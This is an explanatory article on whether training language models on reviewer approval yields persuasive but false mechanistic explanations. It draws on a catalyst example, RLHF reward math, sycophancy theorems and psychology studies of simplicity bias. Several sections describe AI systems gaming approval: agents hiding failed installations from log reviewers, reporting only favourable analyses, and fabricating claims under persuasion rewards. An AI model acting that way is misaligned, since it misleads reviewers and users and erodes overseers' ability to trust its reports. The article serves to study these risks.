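# Persuasive but False Mechanistic Explanations from AI Models Trained for Reviewer Approval

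## Mechanistic explanations, reviewers and approval as a training signal

A mechanistic explanation describes the parts and processes that produce a phenomenon and the conditions under which they do so. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write such explanations on request in almost any field. Their developers train them partly on approval. Reviewers, who may be people or other AI models, compare candidate answers and pick the ones they judge better, and training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those.

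Training on approval is particularly risky for explanations because a reviewer can often tell within a minute or two whether an explanation is clear and coherent, but checking whether it is true may take an experiment that few reviewers are equipped to run. The training might therefore make a model better at writing convincing mechanistic explanations without making it better at finding correct ones.

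### What a mechanism is, and what only resembles one

Philosophers of science spent years proposing rival definitions of a mechanism. Many now use a minimal one, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). Under this definition, a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organized in such a way that they are responsible for the phenomenon. A mechanism can therefore involve chance, run in loops, or extend through a whole atmosphere, as the greenhouse effect does.

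A mechanistic explanation requires more than a prediction or a correlation. A sailor can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm, so a good prediction need not explain anything. Blood flow in the brain rises while a person works on a mental task, but that correlation doesn't mean blood flow explains thinking. (Both examples come from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.) A causal claim such as "smoking causes lung cancer" comes closer and is enough for many purposes, but it leaves out how smoking leads to a tumour. A mechanistic explanation describes at least some of the steps in between.

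It also has to describe how the thing actually works, not how it might have worked. An account of a merely possible mechanism uses the same nouns, verbs and arrows as an account of the real one, so a reader who has only the text will have trouble telling them apart.

### A catalyst that slows down

A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction without being one of its ingredients. Many industrial catalysts are tiny metal particles on a porous solid, and the reaction happens at active sites on the exposed metal. All of them decay. Argyle and Bartholomew (2015), in *Heterogeneous Catalyst Deactivation and Regeneration*, define a catalyst's activity as its reaction rate at a given time relative to its initial rate, and sort the causes of decay into six mechanisms. One is fouling, in which deposits (often coke, a carbon-rich material) settle on the metal and in the pores and block the active sites.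 Another is sintering, in which heat makes the metal particles merge into larger ones, which expose less surface for the same amount of metal.

Suppose an engineer has a record of the reaction rate, which has fallen by half over a month, and nothing else. Assume, for simplicity, that the rate is proportional to the exposed metal surface. If deposits cover a fraction θ of that surface, then

activity = 1 − θ.

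If the particles have instead grown from diameter d₀ to diameter d, with no metal lost, the total surface has shrunk in proportion to 1/d, and

activity = d₀/d.

An activity of one half means either that deposits cover half the surface or that the particle diameter has doubled, as happens when particles merge in groups of eight. More generally, a coverage of 1 − a(t) reproduces any falling activity a(t) exactly, and so does a diameter of d₀/a(t). Logging the rate every minute instead of every day would give the engineer a more detailed curve, but both mechanisms would still fit it.

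This is underdetermination, which means the available evidence fits two or more rival explanations equally well. Choosing between them takes a discriminating test, an observation or intervention for which they predict different results. The engineer can measure the particles under an electron microscope, since sintering would enlarge them and fouling would not. The engineer can also burn off the deposits. *Application of Catalysts Prepared by Solution Combustion Synthesis in Dry Reforming* reports that coke burns readily in oxygen at about 500 °C, so a catalyst slowed only by coke should recover most of its activity, while one with merged particles should stay slow.

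Anekwe and Isa (2025) point out in *Unlocking catalytic longevity* that burning coke gives off heat, which can create hot spots and ruin the catalyst. A catalyst that fails to recover after the burning test may have sintered during the month or during the test itself, so a careful engineer would measure the particles before and after the burn.

In real catalysts, unlike in the example, carbon deposits and sintering can occur together. In *Ethanol Dehydrogenation over Copper-Silica Catalysts*, chemists made four copper catalysts, ran each for about 14 hours at 325 °C, and examined them before and after. Carbon had built up on all four. In one of them, the average particle size had also grown from 1.3 to 3.1 nanometres, so both processes had occurred. In the catalyst that lost the most activity, the microscope showed only small particles after the run, but X-ray diffraction, which samples much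 more of the material, revealed larger ones. Relying on a single test to tell the two processes apart can therefore lead to a wrong conclusion that a second test would prevent.

Separating the processes sometimes takes a new kind of experiment. As a catalyst slows, the mix of gases around it changes, which alters both the reaction and the decay, so the measured decline increasingly differs from the true one. Littlewood, Weitz and colleagues (2018), in *Kinetic Isoconversion Loop Catalysis*, dealt with this by adjusting the gas flow so that a nickel catalyst always converted the same share of its feed. They could then trace the carbon deposits at 550 °C to one side reaction and identify a second decay process, which they attributed to sintering.

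### Why more of the same data does not help

The statistician Tyler McCormick (2026) generalizes the point in *Position*, showing that when two mechanisms would produce the same observations but imply different answers to a question, no rule for turning the data into a single answer can be reliable for both. Suppose a rule takes the rate curve and returns "deposits" with probability p. If deposits are the cause, the rule is wrong with probability 1 − p. If sintering is the cause, the curve is the same, so the rule still returns "deposits" with probability p and is wrong at least that often. One of these two error rates must be a half or more. More measurements of the same kind do not change this bound.

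This is a worst-case result, and experts can sometimes do better than chance. *A Review on the Design Strategies of Copper-Based Catalysts* reports that sintering often dominates in copper catalysts above 300 °C, so a chemist who knows this can make a better than even guess about a hot copper reactor. But that knowledge came from other experiments, not from the curve.

People, including scientists, routinely settle such cases by picking the explanation that seems best, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, give the example of someone who comes home to a wet lawn and concludes that it rained, though a sprinkler could also have wet it. The usual criteria, which often work, are simplicity, fit with background knowledge and the range of facts explained. McCormick objects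 that choosing the simplest explanation is itself an assumption about the world, which people should state but easily overlook because they like simple explanations.

Medical history has a harmful example in the theory that foul air caused epidemics. Good correlations supported it, since bad smells, stagnant water and sewage did occur alongside disease, and cleaning them up often improved health. But germs explained the same pattern. Settling the question took evidence that could distinguish the two explanations, such as comparisons of households with different water sources and laboratory cultures of microbes.

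McCormick thinks language models make the old problem worse because they tend to turn a set of compatible mechanisms into one fluent story, which he calls narrative collapse. Listing several possible factors avoids it only if the list also shows which factors exclude one another and what evidence would tell them apart. He leaves open the empirical question of how often current models do this, and his argument does not depend on models being badly trained. It suggests that a good answer to the engineer would give deposits or sintering, possibly both, as the cause and ask for the particle sizes.

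### How approval becomes a reward

Would training on approval favour that answer? The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes in outline. First, the language model writes two answers to the same question, and a reviewer marks the better one. Suppose that in answer A the model confidently tells the engineer that coke has blocked the active sites, and adds some appealing chemical detail. In answer B, it explains that the curve fits two mechanisms and asks for a measurement.

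Next, developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a numerical score r and whose job is to predict the reviewers' choices. The usual formula goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952, and also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. In the version in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each answer has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e raised to the power r turns this into

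P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting means adjusting the scores until the choices that reviewers actually made are as probable as possible. If 73 out of 100 reviewers prefer the confident coke story, the reward model will learn to score it about one point above the answer that asks for a measurement. It will do so whatever is going on inside the reactor.

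Then comes reinforcement learning. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives the quantity that training maximizes as

average reward − β × (distance from the original model),

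with the distance measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A large β keeps the model close to where it started. A small one lets it chase the score.

These formulas have no term for truth, so whether an explanation is true can affect its score only through the reviewers. If they know the particle sizes, or refuse to reward a mechanism that nobody has tested, their choices will carry that information into the scores. How strongly an acceptance counts as evidence that an explanation is true then depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which reviewers accept true explanations divided by the rate at which they accept false ones.

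The comparisons are also limited because pairwise choices reveal only differences between scores, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a question would change none of the predicted choices. So when a reviewer compares two false explanations and picks the better written one, a simple choice between two answers records which one the reviewer preferred but doesn't record that both are wrong.

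Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so developers also use AI judges, which are language models prompted to compare or rate answers. Developers can train a reward model on the judge's choices or use its ratings directly as the reward. Either way, the rest of the procedure stays the same, and the judge's habits shape training instead of those of human reviewers.

A judge can also select for approval without any training. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes research systems that work roughly this way. In Co-Scientist, several AI agents generate, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses. Another system, The AI Scientist, runs computational experiments, writes up the results and puts its manuscript through simulated peer review.

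Ranking a model's explanations by a judge's approval can have much the same effect on what a reader sees as training the model for approval, even though ranking leaves the model unchanged. Suppose 5% of a model's explanations are false but so persuasive that the judge would rank them above all the others. A user who asks for one explanation has a 5% chance of seeing one of these. If the system instead draws 20 independent candidates and shows the one the judge ranks highest, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With 100 candidates it is over 99%. The 5% is an invented figure, and if the judge could spot errors, drawing more candidates would help, because it would have more chances to find a correct explanation.

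### Plausible, true and faithful

Plausibility is how likely an explanation seems to be true, and it depends on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that technical terms in a medical explanation may persuade a layperson when a doctor would see that the reasoning is flawed.

A plausible mechanistic explanation can be false, as a study of an industrial catalyst found. Cobalt catalysts turn carbon monoxide and hydrogen into liquid fuels (Fischer–Tropsch synthesis), and chemists long supposed that they decay largely because the metal oxidizes. *Cobalt Fischer-Tropsch synthesis* reports X-ray and magnetic measurements of the cobalt in used catalyst samples from a reactor running under realistic conditions. The researchers ruled out oxidation as a major cause of decay for that catalyst under those conditions, and attributed much of the earlier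 disagreement to a lack of direct measurements. Corral Valero and Raybaud (2020), in *Surface speciation of Co based Fischer-Tropsch catalyst under reaction conditions*, still found no consensus on why cobalt catalysts decay and listed oxidation among the common hypotheses.

A model's explanation of its own answer is faithful if it reflects what actually produced that answer, whether or not it is right about the catalyst. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that a model can be both wrong and faithful. For example, it might blame sintering because the reactor ran hot and report that this was its reason, when the real cause is coke. An explanation can also be convincing but unfaithful. Suppose the engineer's question hints at coke, and the model chooses coke because of the hint but offers a chemical argument that had no part in its choice. That explanation would fail a faithfulness test even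 if coke were the real cause, while the first would pass despite getting the chemistry wrong.

### Three claims

The suspicion that approval training breeds persuasive falsehoods contains three claims, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

- **The incentive exists.** At least some of the time, approval training gives a convincing false explanation more reward than a less appealing true one. Theory bears on this, and so do direct tests of what reward models and AI judges prefer.
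- **Models act on it.** Training on approval actually makes models produce more such explanations. This does not follow from the incentive, because the difference in reward may be too small to matter or the penalty for drifting may hold the model back. Testing it means comparing models before and after training, or models with different rewards.
- **Experts are taken in.** People who know the field accept the false explanations under the conditions in which they normally review. A study of lay readers cannot establish this. Nor does a fooled expert reveal much about training, since a model that nobody trained on approval can also make a fluent mistake.

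## Why approval loses its value as evidence when a model is trained to win it

Bayes's rule tells a reader how far an acceptance should change their mind. In its odds form,

odds of truth after acceptance = odds before × P(accepted | true) / P(accepted | false).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, and its denominator is the false-acceptance rate.

Suppose one in ten of a model's explanations is true, and reviewers accept 90% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 explanations, 100 are true and 90 of those pass. If reviewers also accept 20% of the 900 false ones, another 180 pass, and 33% of the accepted explanations are true (90 out of 270). If they accept 80% of the false ones, 720 pass, and that share drops to 11% (90 out of 810). Before review, an explanation had a 10% chance of being true, so in the second case the reader learns almost nothing from the approval.

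False trust is the share of accepted explanations that are wrong, here 67% or 89%. It is easy to confuse with the false-acceptance rate, which is the share of false explanations that reviewers accept. Reviewers who accept only a fifth of the false explanations can still be wrong about two of every three explanations they accept, because so many of the explanations they reviewed were false.

Lowering the false-acceptance rate usually does the most to make approval better evidence. In the case where reviewers accept 20% of false explanations, 33% of the explanations they approve are true. Accepting every true explanation would raise that share only to 36%, whereas cutting the false-acceptance rate to 1% would raise it to 91%. If reviewers are so strict that they reject many true explanations, accepting more of those could also raise the share considerably.

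Approval training can raise the false-acceptance rate without any change in the reviewers. Suppose reviewers accept 10% of clumsy false explanations and 90% of polished ones. If one false explanation in eight is polished and the rest are clumsy, reviewers accept 20% of false explanations overall. If training raises the polished share to seven in eight, they accept 80%. Their approval is then much weaker evidence that an explanation is true, and a false-acceptance rate measured before training no longer applies.

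### Polish without information

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) bases a general account of AI-made false positives on this ratio. They argue that scientists have long treated persuasiveness as partial evidence, and could do so because persuasive results were hard to produce, but that generative AI now makes such results easy to produce.

They argue in part that polishing an explanation adds no information about whether it is true. They picture a chain that runs from the truth to the primary data, then to the finished explanation, and then to the reviewer's verdict. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, guarantees that no later stage in such a chain contains more information about the truth than an earlier one.

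In the catalyst example, the only data are a rate curve that coke deposits and sintering explain equally well. A model can rewrite its deposit explanation ten times, with richer chemistry and a clearer diagram, without making sintering any less likely, because nobody examined a particle between drafts. An AI judge that reads only the finished text has no further evidence about the catalyst, so its approval cannot supply the missing information either. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) defines the "observability gap" as the fraction of the uncertainty about causes that the observations leave unresolved. For an engineer choosing between deposits and sintering from the curve alone, the gap is 1, its maximum.

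The inequality holds only if no other information about the truth enters along the way. A model may have learned from its training data that copper catalysts often sinter above 300 °C, and its first draft could then contain information that the curve lacks. Good writing also has a legitimate use, because a muddled explanation can hide what a reviewer needs to see. Kamitani and Shirakawa allow for this, since later steps cannot create information but can differ in how much they lose.

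Kamitani and Shirakawa think readers find polish convincing because they misjudge how surprising a good fit is. A fluent model rarely produces anything outside the small set of texts that look convincing. Readers instead treat a detailed explanation as one pick from an enormous range of possible texts, so they think a false one would be unlikely to match the facts so neatly. In an illustrative example, the reader assumes that a false output has a one in a million chance of looking convincing when the real chance is one in fifty, and so overestimates the strength of the evidence by a factor of 20,000. Kamitani and Shirakawa call this overestimate, measured on a logarithmic scale, phantom evidence. The coke story is an extreme case because it would have fitted any falling curve.

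A false explanation has a 2% chance of convincing reviewers in a single attempt. Showing them only the most convincing of 20 independent attempts raises that chance to 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, as with the ranked candidates in the previous section. If reviewers accept 90% of true explanations, the likelihood ratio falls from 45 to about 2.7. For a reader who started at 10%, the probability that an accepted explanation is true falls from 83% to 23%. With 35 attempts, a convincing false explanation is more likely than not. This calculation slightly overstates the drop because true explanations would also benefit from repeated attempts, but even if reviewers accepted all of them, the ratio would be only 3. A reader who sees only the selected explanation and doesn't know how many attempts were made cannot tell whether to use 45 or 2.7.

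Additional approvals add less evidence when the reviewers' verdicts are correlated. Kamitani and Shirakawa use a simple statistical model for results from a shared source, in which n results with correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. By that formula, a panel of ten AI judges whose verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 provides less evidence than two independent judges.

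All these figures are illustrative. Kamitani and Shirakawa concede that in practice the number of attempts often has no unique value, because nobody can list every analysis a researcher might have tried.

### How training moves probability

Training, unlike selection, changes the model itself. For the objective given in the previous section, average reward minus β times the distance from the original model, the optimum has a simple form:

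new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(r/β).

Suppose a model has two answers to some question. It starts out giving a messy true mechanism 80% of the time and a neat false one 20% of the time. Reviewers like neatness, and the reward model scores the neat answer one point higher. Let p be the neat answer's share after training. Raising p a little earns reward at a rate of 1 and increases the penalty at a rate of β × [ln(p/0.2) − ln((1 − p)/0.8)]. At the optimum the two rates are equal, which rearranges to

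p/(1 − p) = (0.2/0.8) × exp(1/β).

With a one-point lead, the neat but wrong answer's share rises from 20% to about 40% at β = 1. Lower values of β hold the model less tightly to its starting behaviour, and the share reaches 65% at β = 0.5 and 93% at β = 0.25.

Training on a reward has the same form as updating by Bayes's rule. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) draws the parallel formally, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood. If the neat answer leads by one point of reward, 73% of reviewers prefer it, which is odds of 2.7 to 1. At β = 1, training multiplies the neat answer's odds by 2.7, as a Bayesian would after seeing evidence that favoured its truth by 2.7 to 1. At β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds by 2.7 twice, or about 7.4. If the reviewers' taste for neatness has nothing to do with truth, the odds should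 stay unchanged.

Developers can reach the stronger setting without choosing it. Some train in rounds and measure drift from the latest model instead of the original. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds have the same theoretical optimum as a single round with β divided by k, so two rounds at β = 1 would also take the neat answer to 65%. In the paper's experiments, the reward model's scores matched this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with repeated rounds than with a lower β, a difference the formula does not explain.

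The reweighting cannot produce an answer that the starting model had no chance of giving. As β approaches zero, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring answers that the starting model could already give, according to the textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

### From agreement to neatness

The most careful theory of when this process goes wrong concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's false beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the formula above, but its first three theorems apply to any behaviour that can be scored answer by answer.

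By the first theorem, training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour has a positive covariance with exp(r/β) among the starting model's answers. By the second, gentle training makes a behaviour more common if answers that show it score higher on average than answers that don't. The third theorem gives a similar condition for drawing N answers and keeping the best, but it replaces the exponential with an answer's rank by reward, raised to the power N − 1.

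When training is stronger, average rewards no longer reliably predict whether it will favor true or false explanations. Suppose 80% of a model's explanations are true and score 1, 19% are false and unconvincing and score 0, and 1% are false but very convincing and score 6. The false ones average only 0.3, so the reward model seems to favor true explanations. At β = 5, training reduces the false share from 20% to about 19%. At β = 1, where training is stronger, the false share rises to 66%, nearly all of it the very convincing kind. Shapira and colleagues warn of such reversals, which are caused by a few rare answers with extreme rewards.

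Their fourth theorem links the learned reward's preference for agreement to the reviewers' choices. It uses the log-odds that reviewers prefer an answer endorsing the user's false belief to one correcting it, averaged over all such pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the reviewers' choices, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when this number is positive, because under that formula the log-odds of a choice are the difference between the two answers' scores. A fifth theorem covers reward models that fit imperfectly, provided the bias is larger than an allowance for the misfit.

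Reviewers can prefer agreement in most pairs and still train a reward that favours correction. Suppose reviewers compare each of ten endorsements with the same correction. Nine of the endorsements win 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it loses 99% of the time. The endorsements win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are negative because the one near-certain loss outweighs the nine mild preferences.

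So approval training doesn't automatically amplify sycophancy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also interprets the theorems as showing that the bias in the comparisons determines whether sycophancy rises or falls. Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. Where the correcting answers averaged higher, selecting the top-scoring answer from a larger pool made sycophancy less common.

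The first three theorems apply unchanged to neat but false mechanisms. The algebra of the other two also applies, because it requires only that answers fall into two groups, which here can be "neat and false" and "messy and true". The evidence of a bias does not carry over. Agreement is a relation between the prompt and the response, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) observes, so researchers can test for it by changing the user's stated opinion and leaving the facts alone. Simplicity and coherence are properties of the answer itself, so there is no equally clean way to test for them.

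A deeper difference is that endorsing a false belief is always a mistake, whereas a simple, coherent mechanism is often the right one. Chacón Sartori uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and unifying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. Reviewers can judge coherence from the text alone, and Chacón Sartori argues that language models therefore learn to produce lovely explanations. Even if that is right, favouring lovely explanations could move a model towards the truth on some questions and away from it on others. We cannot tell from the theorems which kind of question is more common.

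This difference also undermines the remedy that Shapira and colleagues derive for sycophancy. Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model endorses a false premise, which is the smallest change to training that stops sycophancy from growing. A similar penalty on neatness would penalize neat explanations that are true. They also see their analysis as support for replacing human raters with explicit rules or AI feedback. That helps only if the rules don't have the same bias, and in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), automated rubrics that defined supportiveness as validation and less correction also amplified agreement.

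### Reviewers who see only part of the situation

A reviewer who isn't swayed by style can still reward the wrong thing if they don't see enough. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study reviewers who observe part of what happened, form a belief about the rest and favour whatever looks better given that belief.

In their main example, an AI agent installs software while the reviewer reads the log. If an installation fails, the agent can suppress the error message. When a log never mentions the program, the agent may not have tried to install it, which is harmless, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the failure. Reviewers who think hiding is unlikely will rate that log above one that shows an error, so training on their ratings will favour hiding failures.

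Let A be the behaviour that is truly best and B the one that looks best to reviewers, and suppose neither is both. Then B looks better than A but is actually worse, so apparent value minus true value is larger for B. For any behaviour, this difference equals the average amount by which reviewers overestimate it minus the average amount by which they underestimate it. Reviewers must therefore overestimate B more than A, underestimate it less, or both.

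Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification when it reduces real value. For example, an agent might fill the log with detail to reassure a suspicious reviewer who would have been better off with a short log and a working program. A model that writes explanations could do either. It might run five analyses and report only the two that favour coke, or spend its effort on reassuring tests that don't bear on the question.

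The proof assumes that reviewers provide unlimited comparisons and that the same events always produce the same observations. It also assumes that the model can observe the whole situation, so it fits the case of the model with five analyses better than the engineer's original question, where neither the model nor the reviewer knows the particle sizes. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), attributes part of the problem to reward models that receive more information than the reviewers saw, and proposes giving reward models only what the reviewers saw.

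The gap disappears if reviewers know exactly how the model behaves and reason perfectly about it, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. Such reviewers would discount a silent log according to how often this model hides failures. They would be using the correct false-acceptance rate in Bayes's rule, and they would need a new figure after every round of training. Another approach is to remove the incentive to mislead. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that, with a perfect verifier, this happens once the expected penalty for exposed deception exceeds the gain from it.

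### Where the argument weakens

Training increases the share of explanations that reviewers prefer, whether or not they are true. If reviewers in the earlier example preferred the messy true mechanism by one point, its share would rise from 80% to 92% at β = 1 and to 97% at β = 0.5. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows that the same reweighting raises quality when the reward matches quality and can amplify the error when it doesn't.

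Real rewards presumably match quality in part. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat a score as true quality plus an error and ask how quality changes as one selects for higher and higher scores. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If quality and error both follow bell curves and quality varies more, selection keeps raising quality. If the error is also independent of quality and has half its variance, about two thirds of a very high score comes from quality.

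The dangerous case is a heavy-tailed error, meaning that huge overestimates are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. In an example where the largest errors go with the lowest quality, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that quality falls to its minimum as the score climbs. The penalty for drifting from the starting model may not prevent this. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes how, with heavy-tailed rewards, the score can grow without limit while the usual measure of that drift stays small. Whether this case applies to explanations depends on how badly reviewers overrate the most persuasive false ones, which has to be measured.

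The argument is also weaker where reviewers can check an explanation. Kamitani and Shirakawa illustrate this from their own field, the reconstruction of images from brain activity. If a judge asks only whether a reconstruction looks realistic, perhaps 95% of genuine ones and 90% of spurious ones pass, for a likelihood ratio of 1.06. If the judge must use the reconstruction to pick the true image from 100 candidates, 90% of genuine ones and about 1% of spurious ones might succeed, for a ratio of 90. These figures are hypothetical too, but they show how much the value of approval depends on the question the reviewer asks. An engineer who asks for particle sizes before and after the month makes a similar change to the question.

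Reviewers can check an explanation by waiting to see the outcome before rating it. *RLHS* (2025) argues that people's judgments of outcomes they have already experienced are less uncertain, and harder to influence, than their forecasts. An engineer who rates the coke explanation after burning off the deposits will give better feedback than one who rates it on first reading. Reviewers can also estimate their false-acceptance rate by planting explanations they know to be false.

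In some fields, the easiest way to convince a reviewer is to be right. A computer proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a model can earn its reward only by finding one, although the formal statement may still fail to capture what people meant. A model is in nearly the same position when its explanation has to predict the particle sizes in several future runs. But the test has to stay outside the model's control. Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that if developers train a model against a learned judge that sees only the text, the model can learn to win the judge's approval, which then loses its value as evidence too.

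A competent starting model offers some protection as well. If the neat false mechanism starts with a probability of 0.1% instead of 20%, a one-point lead at β = 1 raises it only to about 0.3%. The risk is therefore greatest on questions where the model is already unsure of the mechanism, which are often the ones people most want explained.

The theory doesn't determine the size of the incentive. Its formulas assume perfect optimization and take the reward gap and the starting probabilities as inputs. If the neat mechanism in the example led by only a hundredth of a point, its probability would rise from 20% to 20.2%, and no one would notice. Some rewards do produce large effects. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model rewarded only for shifting a listener's beliefs went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six. But that model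 was rewarded directly for persuasion, while reviewers who rate explanations are at least trying to reward the truth.

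## Psychology experiments on what makes an explanation seem true

Whether approval training favours neat but false mechanisms depends largely on what reviewers find convincing. Psychologists have studied this by writing explanations, changing one feature at a time, and asking people to rate the results or choose between them. None of these studies involved a model trained for its readers' approval, but they show which features reviewers would tend to reward, and a few also test whether experts resist those features.

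### One cause or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always caused both symptoms, while two other diseases caused one symptom each. Without information about how common the diseases were, 96% of students chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. This was sensible, because if all three diseases are equally rare, an alien is more likely to have one of them than two.

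In a larger experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease, and varied the numbers between groups. In the most lopsided version, 50 aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms, 610 had one of the other two diseases, and 620 had the other. If the diseases occur independently, about 67% of aliens have both of these (610/750 × 620/750) and 7% have the single disease that causes both symptoms, so the pair is ten times as likely. Even so, 39% of the students in that group chose the single disease.

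Lombrozo measured the bias by comparing the students with an ideal reasoner who uses Bayes's rule, treating the share who chose an explanation as the group's probability for it. The students' choices fitted a group that used the disease frequencies correctly but started out favouring the single cause by about 4 to 1 (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). When the pair was twice as likely as the single disease, for example, this model predicts odds of 4 × 1/2, or 2 to 1, on the single disease. Those odds equal a probability of 67%, which matches the 67% of students who chose it. The model predicts an even split only when the pair is about four times as likely.

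Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain this. On a separate page, 69% of the students solved a problem that required the same kind of multiplication, and those who solved it were not significantly more likely to choose the pair.

Students chose the simpler explanation less often when Lombrozo did the multiplication for them. She told another group how many aliens had each pair of diseases, in a case where the relevant pair was one and a half times as likely as the single disease. Only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% of the students who had faced the same odds without that figure. When students were asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, 46% chose the single disease, which was not significantly different from 61%. People therefore rely on simplicity most when they have to work out for themselves how probable the rival explanations are.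 Readers of scientific explanations are usually in that position, and a model leaves them in it if it never mentions how often the rival mechanisms occur.

Choosing an explanation can also affect how people remember the evidence. Lombrozo showed 108 students slides of individual aliens testing positive or negative for each disease, and later asked how common the diseases had been. In the group where the pair was twice as likely, students who had chosen the single disease estimated that 19% of aliens had it. Those who had chosen the pair estimated 8%, and the true figure was 7%. Lombrozo argues that the students inflated the figure because they had already committed to the explanation. If so, a reviewer who accepts a neat mechanism may later remember the evidence for it as stronger than it was.

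### Counting only the unexplained causes

An explanation can name many causes and still seem simple. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, described two diseases that together produce an alien's symptoms, and a third disease that can cause both. In one explanation, the alien had all three diseases, and the third had caused the other two. In the other, the alien had only the two, which had developed independently. Most people (83%) preferred the three-disease explanation. When the third disease would have accounted for only one other disease, 44% chose the longer explanation.

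These results make sense if people count only the causes that an explanation leaves unexplained. The three-disease explanation leaves one, and the alternative leaves two. In the version that split people evenly, both leave one. The sample was only 36 people after Pacer and Lombrozo removed those who failed reading checks. But the pattern held in a second experiment with 291 people, who first saw how often each combination of diseases occurred in 120 aliens. They behaved as though the explanation with a single root cause had a prior probability of 69%.

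Suppose a model tells the engineer whose catalyst is slowing that a faulty valve overheated the reactor, and that the heat both deposited coke and merged the metal particles (sintering). This explanation names three causes (the valve, the coke and the sintering) but leaves only the valve unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo's results suggest that many readers would prefer it to an explanation in which coke and sintering arose separately, even if nobody had checked the valve.

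People also tend to overlook what an explanation rules out. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, asked about old clocks that run slow and skip hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems, worn gears cause slow running, and a winding malfunction causes skipped hours. If each fault is present in 80% of clocks, independently of the others, then

P(spring-plugs only) = 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2%

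P(gears and winding only) = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8%.

The explanation with two faults is four times as likely, because it requires only one common fault to be absent, while the simpler one requires two. Across three studies with 982 people, participants paid too little attention to these absences, which biased them towards the simpler explanation. The bias shrank when Vrantsidis and Lombrozo rewrote the scenarios so that the absence of a fault visibly mattered. Similarly, "Coke caused the decline" implies that sintering did not, and a reader may judge the claim without considering how likely the particles were to stay unchanged in a hot reactor.

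### When people prefer more causes

People do not always prefer explanations with fewer causes. Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues found in 2017 that, for everyday events, people preferred explanations that cited several causes. They suggested that people want an explanation to make the outcome seem inevitable. *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?*, a Psychonomic Society commentary on the work, offers the less troubling reading that people have learned that such events usually do have several causes, just as a plant needs good soil, sun and water to thrive.

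According to *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* (Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, 2022), participants in work by Samuel Johnson and colleagues (2019) thought simple explanations were more probable before considering the evidence, but complex ones were more likely to produce that evidence if true. In the 2022 study, 233 people rated the simple explanation higher on both measures. A follow-up reproduced both results and traced the difference partly to whether the wording implied that a patient's symptoms occur independently of each other.

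How many causes people prefer in an explanation also depends on how the causes relate to the effects. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment with 544 adults. People preferred a single cause most strongly when there were two separate effects to explain, as with Treda's symptoms. The preference was modest when a single effect could come from one cause or from two causes acting together. When either of two causes could have produced a single effect on its own, people preferred the explanation that cited both.

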